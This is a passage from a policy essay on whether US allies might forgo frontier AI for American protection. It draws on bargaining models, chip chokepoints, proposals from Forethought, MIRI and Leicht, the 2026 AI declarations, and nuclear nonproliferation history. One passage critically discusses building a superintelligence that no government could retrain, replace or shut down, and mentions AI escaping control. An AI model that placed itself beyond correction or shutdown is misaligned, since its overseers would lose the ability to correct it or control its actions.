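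Distrust starts to matter again when the ally has a decent substitute. Let B be the value of its own frontier model as a replacement for the American ones, and suppose that the model brings no other benefits and that accepting brings no extra protection. The ally then refuses when B is greater than qA, which is the same as:

$$\frac{B}{A} > q$$

If the ally thinks American access has a 90% chance of lasting, it will refuse only if its own model would be more than 90% as useful. If it thinks the chance is 60%, just over 60% is enough. Each episode like the one in June therefore lowers the standard a national model has to meet.

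Whether an allied model meets it depends on the task. Mistral Large 4 may be nearly as good as an American model for summarising documents, and is probably much worse at finding unknown flaws in software. But most proposed limits would let an ally keep a model for summarising documents, so only the harder tasks belong in F. Allied models are weakest at those tasks, which favours the harsher version for now.

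### What the promise would be worth to Washington

An ally that can't build frontier AI gives up little by promising not to. The promise is also worth little to Washington, which would be taking on a military risk to prevent something unlikely to happen.

Mistral might not have to change anything to stay under Belfield's limit. Its Large 4 model uses only 52 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of text. On an assumed 40 trillion tokens, the main training run would have taken about 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, an eighth of the limit. Later training would add to that, but probably not enough to reach the limit.

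The promise could become more valuable with time. If open models keep matching closed ones within months, many allied developers will soon be able to build models with the hacking skills that alarmed Washington in June. A limit on capability would then affect companies that a limit on computing power would miss.

Washington might also want the inspections to help trace chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. A registry of chips in allied countries would help show where chips are being smuggled out. But Washington could ask for a registry without asking allies to forgo frontier AI.

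### Chokepoints that allies control

Some allies could respond to US pressure by applying their own. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2025 Taiwan made about 90% of leading-edge AI chips, South Korea about 6% and the United States about 3%, according to *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms. South Korea's SK Hynix supplied 62% of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, according to 2024–25 figures in *Who Owns the Future?* by Visuals for Humans. The Atlantic Council also lists chip fabrication and high-bandwidth memory among US weaknesses.

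Some of these companies give their governments more leverage than others. Taiwan has the largest share of chipmaking but the least freedom to use it as leverage, because it relies on American help against China. South Korea relies on US troops and would hesitate to withhold memory chips. The Netherlands is in a stronger position, but ASML's machines contain American parts, so a Dutch embargo would risk an American one in return. Canada and Germany, which are funding Cohere and its German partner, have nothing comparable to ASML.

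An embargo would quickly hurt both sides, so it is better suited to deterring a cutoff than to winning concessions. If Washington expected the Netherlands to retaliate, it would be less likely to withdraw models from Dutch users, and q would rise. Europe 2031 similarly suggests that foreign governments will hesitate to cut off a continent whose data centres hold a large share of the world's AI computing power. Such leverage helps an ally refuse an American demand. It could also make accepting one less dangerous, because the ally could punish a broken promise.

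### Signing without complying

An ally under pressure could also agree and then do little. Europeans already respond to some American demands in a similar way. Alexandra de Hoop Scheffer of the German Marshall Fund says Trump "treats collective defense as leverage" by tying US troops in Europe to allied help in the Middle East. European governments replied that they would contribute on their own terms, once there was a deal with Iran, as she explains in *Trump wants to be on the winning side*. The 5% pledge falls due long after Trump's term, and South Korea's parliament was slow to approve the promised investments.

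None of these cases involved deception or AI, but they suggest that an ally would first try to delay. It could accept a limit in principle, ask for years to set up inspections, and meanwhile buy chips that it said were for science or industry. A government ready to cheat could split a large training run between several data centres, or pay a company in a country outside the agreement to do the training. Belfield's chip registry and audits would make the largest violations hard to hide, but would help much less against better algorithms or further training of downloaded models.

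Besch and Varma, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argue that American power in Europe was durable and efficient because it rested both on bases, intelligence ties and technology, and on trust, which led Europeans to align with Washington politically. Without that trust, Washington could still use its control of chips and cloud services to get an ally to sign a limit on frontier AI, but it would need more inspectors and would have to keep threatening that ally for as long as it wanted the limit to hold.

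## The view that restraint should not rest on an American guarantee

If Washington had to threaten an ally indefinitely to keep it to a limit on AI, the arrangement would suit neither side for long. Some researchers would leave out the American guarantee altogether and have allies rely on chips that the United States needs, companies that want foreign customers, a coalition of smaller states, or a shared fear of the technology. Most of these researchers worry about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything, which could give whoever controls it overwhelming power or escape control entirely.

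### Chips in exchange for access

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has published a plan for middle powers that expect to fall behind. The author assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence, and that the United States could end up with nearly all the world's economic output. The author argues that Washington needs Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for now to beat China, so they should keep supplying chips and diplomatic support, and insist on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces.

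The author advises these countries not to develop frontier AI themselves, because catching up looks very hard. An ally that followed the plan would in practice forgo frontier AI without having promised anyone that it would, and in return it would get access to models rather than protection. That access might be enough to keep the country prosperous. AI creates value only when combined with factories, skilled workers and suppliers, most of which are outside the United States. Competition between AI companies could also hold prices down.

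Allies could make a cutoff expensive by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, by becoming customers that AI companies cannot afford to lose, and by buying large stakes in those companies once they go public. Allies would then rely more on American self-interest than on goodwill.

Allies could lose this leverage once the United States has superintelligence and no longer needs their chips. The proposed remedy, borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is to give allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. The United States might even put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

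Washington would have to accept this arrangement in advance and not build defences or backup sites later. It would also have to believe that a British prime minister would destroy buildings in Texas, which is at least as hard to believe as extended deterrence.

If all this fails, allies should demand that superintelligence be built to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked. But this safeguard would bind the United States only if no American government could retrain the system, replace it or bomb its computers, which means permanently handing military and political power to an AI. The author admits that this might seem insane to Americans. It would also be very hard to verify, because inspecting how a company trained the system would not show whether people could still overpower it.

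Allies lose bargaining power as the American lead grows, so the author wants them to start negotiating early, for example by asking to see the rules of behaviour for AI systems used in the US government.

### The threat to turn to China

Forethought's author pairs the offer of chips with a threat. If the United States refuses access to frontier AI, allies should be ready to get it from China and sell China chips and chipmaking machines in return. The author grants that no mainstream politician would propose this today, but thinks that without a believable alternative, allies can only ask for favours.

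An ally that makes the threat could lose the protection it still has. In the earlier invented figures for the ally's choice, defence was worth 100 and model access 20. Suppose the threat raises the chance that access continues from 60% to 90%, a gain worth 6. If it also makes Washington more than 6 percentage points less likely to defend the ally, the ally is worse off. If access were worth as much as defence, the ally could tolerate a drop of up to 30 points in the chance of being defended. The threat therefore makes sense mainly for a government that already expects AI to matter about as much as its own defence.

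Washington would probably react strongly, because keeping advanced chips from China is a central aim of its AI policy. An ally would have to prepare its alternative openly enough to convince American officials, who might then decide that it had already changed sides. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment describes a less deliberate version of this in *The Awareness Gap*, warning that middle powers that underestimate AI progress could blunder into "uneasy dependencies on US adversaries".

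Also, only some of the countries the plan is for can use the threat. Taiwan and Japan need American help against China itself, so the threat would be more convincing from the Netherlands, which is far away and has ASML's machines to sell. Even then, the Netherlands would be replacing one unreliable supplier with another, which has recently proposed controls on exporting model weights.

### Contracts with AI companies

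Leicht prefers agreements that the US government does not have to sign. In June 2026, a week after Washington restricted Anthropic's models, he argued that a technology treaty would be too easy to derail, because a quarrel over trade or defence could spread to it. He proposes that middle powers build data centres quickly and rent the capacity to American AI companies. In return, any model sold in the United States would also be sold in the host country. If Washington later tried to cut that country off, companies such as Nvidia and Anthropic would lobby for an exception to protect their business.

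The events of that month show two problems with such a contract. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep serving foreign customers, but it had to obey an export order regardless of what it had promised them. A promise of equal treatment would also have covered less than an ally might expect. It would not have kept Fable 5 available to foreign users during the shutdown, because Americans lost access too, and it would not have guaranteed general access to Mythos 5, which was never on general sale in the United States.

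Companies could still help to shorten a cutoff by lobbying, as Anthropic did through its negotiations in June. Trump opposes American companies building data centres abroad, but this may not block Leicht's plan, since the host countries could build them themselves, though they would still need American chips.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has come closest to exchanging independence for access to American AI. The UAE was the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of very large data centres. According to Chatham House, it gave up its hopes of full technological independence in return for American models and heavy investment, and used its capital and energy to get good terms. Few allies have as much of either to spare. Giving up an ambition is also a looser commitment than accepting a limit on training that inspectors could check.

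Leicht does not think such deals remove the risk. In his view, a country that wants to be certain of access needs a frontier model of its own. He estimates that the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea could build one together for about $500 billion over four years, using some 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that each six months of delay would add $100 billion. He expects Washington would respond with tariffs, cuts in intelligence sharing, and limits on chips and AI coding tools. He also thinks the project probably won't happen, so in his account allies are kept from building frontier AI mainly by cost and American pressure.

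### An agreement that starts without the superpowers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* defines the "Vassal's Wager" as the strategy of joining one superpower and hoping that it wins the race to superintelligence. The wager succeeds only if that superpower builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a ruinous war with its rival, and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

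Suppose an ally gives the first of these a 60% chance and each of the other three 80% (the figures are invented). The wager then has about a 31% chance of succeeding. If the ally became certain that Washington would respect its sovereignty, that chance would rise only to 38%. On this view, doubts about American reliability are a fairly small part of the problem, since even a loyal United States could lose the race or lose control of its AI.

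The same research group has drafted an agreement for middle powers that would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued with dangerous research, members would impose the same penalties at the same time, starting with tighter export controls and ending with full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The group hopes the United States and China would eventually join, because each could isolate the other by joining first.

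A coalition of rich American allies would struggle to reach the population threshold. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have more than a quarter of the world's output but, by rough current figures, about 9% of its people. They would need to add India, or several countries the size of Indonesia or Brazil.

Until the United States joined, members would also have to restrict the American AI services that their companies and hospitals use, imposing on themselves much of the cutoff that allies now fear. A NATO member would be in an especially strange position, because it might claim a right to attack the country it relies on for defence.

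Critics of the draft point out that Washington could press members one at a time, for example by offering Japan lower tariffs, promising Britain early access to new models, and reminding Poland how much it wants American troops. The drafters concede that their first version does not address this. They suggest very heavy penalties for leaving, but say the agreement ultimately needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expects even a successful American superintelligence to end its independence would be hard to buy off.

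That answer is only partly convincing. The penalty for leaving would keep Poland in the coalition only if it outweighed the loss of American protection, and a government that foresaw such a penalty might never join. The deep conviction would also have to survive elections in dozens of countries.

A further objection is that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses to reach superintelligence first if they believed it was two to five years away. The drafters agree that sanctions might not be enough at that stage, which is why they included the right of self-defence. They think trade and diplomacy could be enough if the coalition formed early.

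### An agreement led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would start with the two superpowers. Under Article I of its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), no party may develop superintelligence or allow anyone on its territory to do so. Parties could still use some forms of AI under international supervision. MIRI's *Summary* describes ways for governments that don't trust each other to verify compliance, procedures for settling disputes and for leaving, and sanctions against states that develop superintelligence. As a last resort, MIRI would accept narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

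An American ally would sign this agreement on the same terms as the United States. It would give up superintelligence because Washington was doing the same under inspection, so its decision would depend little on the value of Article 5.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) relies on shared fear to bring rivals together. It compares its plan to wartime alliances whose members still distrusted each other but feared a common enemy more. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Churchill welcomed the Soviet Union as a partner against Hitler after years of condemning communism.

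MIRI thinks the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation, which many writers on AI favour, is misleading. Non-proliferation keeps an existing weapon from spreading, whereas MIRI wants to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from creating superintelligence. MIRI agrees with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner that it is hard to stop dangerous AI from spreading while the most advanced systems keep improving. A deal in which allies forgo frontier AI while American companies keep developing it would follow the non-proliferation pattern. By MIRI's reasoning, it would leave the main danger in place even if every ally kept its word.

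MIRI still borrows methods from non-proliferation, such as chip monitoring, export controls and inducements to join. An American security guarantee could be one of those inducements, so a country that hesitated to sign might again have to decide whether to trust Washington.

The wartime comparison has weaknesses too, some of which MIRI acknowledges. Persia and Nazi Germany were visible enemies, while many people doubt that superintelligence is a threat at all. MIRI expects the danger to become clearer, perhaps soon enough to act. Wartime alliances also tend to break up when the danger passes, as the Chinese one did after 1945, and a halt in AI development might have to last for decades.

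The plan would fail if either superpower preferred to race. MIRI imagines a world in which one of them is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has serious doubts about continuing. Nothing Trump and Xi have announced so far suggests that their governments hold these views yet. Leicht thinks Washington is very unlikely to agree to an equal slowdown, because the United States has staked more on advanced AI than China has and would lose more by stopping.

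A newer proposal would require less of allies. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan, published in July, for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would continue towards superintelligence, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year. An ally might keep its own AI programme under this plan if it accepted the same pace and inspections.

### The September statement

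Governments have so far signed much more modest documents. On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland launched a joint statement, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed it. Twelve of the 20 countries are US treaty allies: Norway, Finland, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Turkey. The others are Bahrain, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

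The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). South Korea was not on the list either, so several of the allies with the most serious AI programmes stayed out.

The signatories called on companies to accept mandatory testing, with independent evaluators, before releasing a model. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*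 (2026).

No signatory promised to forgo frontier AI. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the statement is not binding and names no thresholds. A meeting held after a developer has crossed a threshold is also very different from a ban on crossing it. Chatham House calls the statement "just a call to action", though possibly a sign that middle powers are learning to coordinate.

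The signatories also fall far short of the coalition described above. The original 20 countries now have roughly 15% of the world's output and 6% of its population, so they would miss both thresholds even if they all wanted a binding agreement.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws and holding developers liable.

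### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron brought governments and AI companies together in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as the signatory countries. Four civil-society organisations also signed, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. Leaders from Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but their governments are not on the list. BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not sign either.

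The signatories promised to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and improve warnings about serious incidents. ABC Color reports that developers committed to disclosing the known risks of their models, letting qualified outsiders test them, and setting up ways to interrupt a running system. It also reports that governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

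Three large American companies made promises to allied governments without Washington's signature, much as Leicht recommends. Those promises are still vulnerable to American pressure, such as the White House's September request concerning Britain's testers.

The closest the declaration comes to a limit on development is a commitment to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise throughout a model's life. If a government made a limit on training one of those standards, signatory companies would be expected to observe it. But a company could meet the commitments on testing, disclosure and emergency shutdown while training a larger model every year.

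Three days later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain separately agreed with Norway to work more closely on computing, defence, AI security and international rules.

Canada signed both the September statement and the Paris call, and announced its latest investment in Cohere between the two.

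## What stopped US allies from building nuclear weapons

Washington has asked its allies to give up a powerful technology before. From the 1950s to the 1970s, West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered or started nuclear weapons programmes (van Hooft 2026, *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*). None of them has the bomb today. If they held back because they trusted American protection, the recent loss of trust makes any bargain over frontier AI harder, but trust may matter less if they did so because Washington threatened them.

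Vipin Narang, who oversaw nuclear deterrence policy at the Pentagon under Joe Biden, credits US protection with keeping allies from building nuclear weapons. In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that of 34 or 35 formal allies, only France built the bomb because it doubted that the United States would defend it. Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, gives US protection less credit. He thinks Britain feared abandonment too, and points out that more than half of the thirty or so states that have considered nuclear weapons since 1945 were aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of fourteen NATO allies had at least considered the bomb, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. US protection evidently did not stop allies from wanting nuclear weapons, though nearly all of them eventually gave up the idea.

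### What the statistics show

Statistical studies of nuclear proliferation usually treat each country in each year as one observation. They record whether the country was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons, then compare countries that had a nuclear-armed protector with those that did not, allowing for differences such as industrial capacity and dangerous rivals. Some early studies found that a defence pact with a nuclear power made a weapons programme less likely, while others found no effect.

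In 2014 Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber examined why the earlier results conflicted and repeated the comparison with better data on which countries had a security guarantee. They found that countries with a guarantee were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) call this relationship robust in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*.

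Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, from the same year, tests the effects of alliances, foreign nuclear weapons and foreign troops separately. It reports strong evidence that foreign nuclear weapons on a country's soil reduce its motive to build its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do. The two studies may differ partly because many alliances have no terms on nuclear weapons. Neil Narang's *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* finds that allies of a nuclear power are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons when the alliance has precise terms and strong military institutions.

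A general promise to protect an ally seems to do little by itself to stop it from building nuclear weapons. If Washington offered protection in return for limits on AI, a presidential statement would probably achieve less than new deployments or joint planning, which cost more and take longer to arrange.

### The selection problem

Comparing states that receive US guarantees with states that don't can mislead, because the United States tends to protect countries in danger, and those countries have the most reason to want nuclear weapons.

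An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a guarantee lowers the chance that a threatened country starts a weapons programme from 40% to 20%, while a safe country has a 5% chance with or without one. If Washington protects 20 threatened countries and leaves out 20 safe ones, about four protected countries and one unprotected country will start programmes. Comparing the two groups would suggest that guarantees quadruple the risk, even though they halve it for threatened countries.

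The bias can also make guarantees look effective even if they changed nobody's mind. Washington may give its firmest guarantees to governments that have already decided against the bomb, or make that decision a condition of protection. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure what made the countries different, and a leader's private determination to get the bomb is hard to measure.

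Reiter's finding about foreign nuclear weapons has the same problem. Matthew Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser studied where nuclear powers station their weapons abroad. Nuclear powers seem to do this to protect allies and to bring targets within range, and according to Gartzke and Kroenig the pattern does not fit a policy of preventing proliferation. If the hosts were mostly countries in danger, the true effect could be larger than the comparison shows.

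Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that nuclear proliferation can also strengthen a great power's commitment to its ally. A government might therefore start a nuclear weapons programme partly to get a stronger commitment. Justen fears that states could similarly speed up their AI work to gain bargaining power.

All these studies also have few cases to explain, although their data may cover thousands of country-years. According to the Middlebury Institute's summary of Bleek's count, 31 countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 16 have launched one and 10 have acquired usable weapons.

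Researchers can avoid some of this by surveying the same people about different situations. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy experts and officials from sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for their own country acquiring nuclear weapons, from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support). They then rated it again under several hypothetical scenarios.

| Scenario | Average support |
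|---|---|
| Present situation | 1.88 |
| Their country doubles its defence spending | 2.06 |
| The US will defend it only if it spends more | 2.18 |
| The US refuses to defend it, or withdraws its troops | 2.35 |

Nearly half of respondents called the alliance with the United States the main reason their government was not pursuing nuclear weapons. Yet even when they imagined losing it, their average support for nuclear weapons stayed well below the neutral score of 3. The sample was small and not representative, and some respondents may have exaggerated to discourage Washington from leaving. The most useful result for a bargain over AI is that a threat the ally could avoid by complying raised support for nuclear weapons less than a plain withdrawal did (last two rows).

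### Threats against West Germany and others

West Germany is the best-known case for the view that US protection alone was not enough to make allies forgo nuclear weapons. In 1954 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, as part of the deal that let the country rearm and join NATO. He kept looking for other routes to them, including a short-lived project with France and Italy and later a share in a joint NATO nuclear force. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1969. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy concludes from these fifteen years that a protector may also need to threaten to abandon an ally militarily.

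West Germany was unusually vulnerable to a US threat to withdraw protection. Soviet forces stood on its border, and a German bomb would have taken years to build, so the country could have lost American protection long before it had a replacement. In return for forgoing the bomb, West Germany could also see and discuss American nuclear plans through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, set up in 1966, though the American president still decided whether to use the weapons.

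Lanoszka reasonably objects that if fear of abandonment makes allies want the bomb, threatening to abandon them should make them want it more. As the acceptance formula implies, the threat can work only if the ally believes that complying will keep it safe. The survey suggests that this is possible, although even the conditional threat slightly raised interest in nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions has deterred many countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes, especially since the 1970s. Sanctions look less effective than they are because Washington tends to impose them on the countries it has least power over. The countries most dependent on the United States don't start a programme, so Washington never has to punish them.

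Lanoszka doubts that other countries learned this lesson from South Korea and Taiwan, because Washington pressed those two governments quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. That objection is weaker after 1978, when Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which any government could read.

Both sides could accept parts of *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014), which finds that only very powerful states, and weak states without an "ironclad" security guarantee, decide the bomb is essential to their security. A firm guarantee should therefore be enough to keep a weak ally from wanting the bomb, but a very powerful ally might want it anyway.

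Lanoszka argues that allies judge an American guarantee mainly by the conventional US troops on their soil. A large, sudden withdrawal can frighten them into hedging or starting a weapons programme, and Washington then struggles to restore their confidence. He considers economic and technological power Washington's best means of persuading them to stop. His main conclusion is that it is easier to keep an ally from becoming interested in nuclear weapons than to end that interest later.

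This seems to conflict with Reiter's finding that foreign troops make no difference. But a sudden change in the number of troops may matter more than the number itself, since a country can be content with a small American garrison for decades and still be alarmed when a large one starts to leave.

Washington did not always use its leverage to stop allies from building nuclear weapons. In *Defending Frenemies*, a study of US policy towards Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, Taliaferro argues that presidents from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush cared most about containing the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the United States kept aiding Pakistan, which was working on a bomb, because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. An ally that expected to be indispensable for some other purpose could reasonably have treated an American threat as a bluff.

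### South Korea in the 1970s

In South Korea, doubt about the US commitment came before US pressure, so their effects are easier to tell apart than in West Germany. In July 1969 President Richard Nixon said that Asian allies would have to supply most of the soldiers for their own defence. The following year he told South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, that about 20,000 of the more than 60,000 American troops in the country would leave. Park objected strongly. North Korean commandos had tried to kill him in January 1968, and the United States had responded with restraint. The 20,000 troops had left by the spring of 1971.

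Park began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. To get plutonium, his government negotiated with Canada for reactors and with France for a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. South Korea had little immediate civilian need for such a plant, because its first nuclear power station did not begin operating until 1978.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Washington then examined similar purchases by other countries more closely, and by early 1975 American officials had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of developing a weapon. In April 1975, under American and Canadian pressure, South Korea ratified the NPT. North Vietnam captured Saigon the same month, so President Park Chung Hee had just seen an American partner lose a war after American troops had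 left. In June he said publicly that South Korea would have to build its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection.

South Korea still planned to buy a French reprocessing plant after ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Washington threatened its civilian nuclear programme. It held up American export financing for Kori-2, the country's second nuclear power station, while offering more help with civilian technology if President Park cancelled the plant. Canada was also unwilling to complete its reactor sale while the French plan continued.

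In December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, widened the threat by asking whether South Korea was ready to endanger its whole partnership with the United States, including political and security ties, for the sake of the plant. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. That May the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, warned his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review the entire relationship if South Korea pursued nuclear weapons.

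Park began the programme after learning that a third of the American troops would leave, which suggests that doubt about the US commitment helped start it. Other causes may have contributed, since North Korea was a real danger and Park was building up heavy industry and conventional arms at the same time.

There is stronger evidence that American threats helped stop the French deal, because South Korea resisted for months and then gave way within weeks of Sneider's warning. Which threat mattered most is less clear. The loss of Kori-2 would have damaged an economy that badly needed electricity, and South Korea might not have survived without American protection. Lanoszka gives more weight to economic and technological dependence, and calls South Korea an "easy target" because its programme was at an early stage. But Washington made the threats together, so the outcome cannot show whether either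 would have been enough alone.

The pressure did not settle the matter for good. Jimmy Carter campaigned on a promise to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and after he took office in 1977 American officials worried again about the country's nuclear plans. That year a South Korean nuclear scientist proposed that the United States extend to his country the "nuclear umbrella" it had given Japan. This exasperated the American ambassador, because South Korea already had a defence treaty with the United States and American nuclear weapons on its territory. Park's officials either did not know what they had been promised or no longer believed it. Carter eventually dropped the full withdrawal, but South Korea continued to breach its nuclear safeguards into the early 1980s, according to Lanoszka.

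Taiwan resumed suspicious nuclear work after American pressure in the 1970s, and the United States had to intervene again in 1988. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha 2017) counts Japan, along with South Korea and Taiwan, as an ally that took some steps toward nuclear weapons despite a US guarantee.

Japan reacted differently to the same American withdrawal from Asia, signing the NPT in 1970. Junichi Fukuda of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Tokyo told Schneider that tension with the Soviet Union was falling at the time, so Japan did not have to think hard about whether the United States would defend it. Doubt about American protection seems much more dangerous when an ally also feels directly threatened, as Park did.

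### The nuclear umbrella in 2026

Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argue that the American nuclear umbrella is broken. During the Cold War, a Soviet conquest of Europe would have changed the global balance of power, so the United States had a strong reason to risk nuclear war. Today they see Russia as concerned mainly with its neighbours and North Korea's leader as concerned mainly with staying in power. Allies therefore have good reason to question whether an American president would accept nuclear attacks on American cities over a distant regional war.

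The Cipher Brief's *The Nuclear Umbrella is Bent, Not Broken* replies to them that Washington still keeps about 100 nuclear bombs at European bases and takes part in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Colby told NATO defence ministers, "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent." The reply concedes that the 2025 National Security Strategy does not mention extended nuclear deterrence, and that the administration will probably not publish a review of its nuclear policy, though every other administration since 1994 has.

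This evidence shows that the policy continues, but Lind and Press doubt that the United States would act on it in a war, and storing bombs in Europe doesn't resolve that doubt. The reply is more persuasive about the alternatives. Most allies have signed the NPT, many lack the resources for an arsenal, and a new nuclear state would have to manage crises with untested systems. A government might therefore stay under a US nuclear umbrella it only partly trusts because the other choices look worse.

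Van Hooft also expects few governments to rush to build nuclear weapons, since they would struggle to hide the work. He expects more of them to hedge by making some of the technical preparations. The clearest change so far is the spread of precise, long-range conventional missiles among US allies. These missiles can reduce an ally's need for nuclear weapons, but they can also carry nuclear warheads if the ally later builds some. Blankenship (2024) warns more generally that allies find it easier to ignore American wishes as they become more self-reliant.

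Vipin Narang predicted in 2025 that at least one US ally would probably have a "credible latent nuclear capability" between 2030 and 2035, meaning the means to build a bomb fairly quickly. An ally could hedge in this way without ever building a weapon.

Trump's first term suggests that doubts about US commitments may do little on their own to push allies toward nuclear weapons. More than two years into that term, the EastWest Institute's *False Alarm?* found little sign of nuclear weapons activity among US allies and suggested that strong American deployments might explain this. Those deployments are now shrinking, though by less than allies feared in the summer. If Lanoszka is right, the size and suddenness of the next cut will matter more than Trump's remarks about allies.

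### Debates in four allied countries

South Korea has the most serious debate about acquiring nuclear weapons. Van Hooft reports support for them among both the public and the elite, and says the country's leaders have asked the United States to explore nuclear sharing. In a 2024 survey by the political scientist Victor Cha, 53% of South Korean elites opposed acquiring nuclear weapons. But a majority said they would support it if the White House returned to an "America First" policy that denigrated allies and sought retrenchment.

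The two governments had tried to settle the question in April 2023 with the Washington Declaration. South Korea recommitted to the NPT, and the United States promised it more insight into American nuclear planning and more influence over how the two would carry out nuclear operations. This is the closest recent example of an ally accepting a limit in exchange for American protection. The new element was a say in American planning, which is closer to Justen's power-sharing than to a simple promise of defence. The declaration also came before the doubts of 2025 and 2026, so it does not show that South Korea would accept the same terms now.

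Talk of building nuclear weapons was long nearly taboo in Japan. Fukuda says Japan might consider them if it lost confidence in American protection or if South Korea built them first. He says this would be far from his preferred outcome but better than siding with China. Japan can already enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel, so it would start from a stronger technical position than South Korea did in the 1970s.

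Poland has repeatedly asked to join NATO's nuclear sharing, under which allied aircraft would carry American nuclear bombs in a war. It has also said it would welcome French weapons. Reiter's results suggest that foreign weapons would reduce any Polish interest in building a national arsenal more than another written assurance would. US Vice President JD Vance has questioned whether putting American weapons in Poland makes sense.

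Germany has less legal room to build nuclear weapons, because it renounced them again in the 1990 treaty that prepared for its reunification. It is coordinating on deterrence with France and Britain instead. In March 2026 President Macron announced a larger French arsenal and joint exercises with several allies. But *What Allies Want*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes European allies as wanting to keep the American nuclear commitment while they take on more of the conventional defence.

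Opinion is also shifting slightly in the United States, where some strategists now discuss "friendly proliferation", in which Washington would accept or even help an ally's nuclear programme. CSIS (2026) finds that most American experts still oppose the idea but that curiosity about it is growing. If Washington adopted this policy, it would stop making the kind of threats that helped to end Park's programme.

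### What carries over to AI

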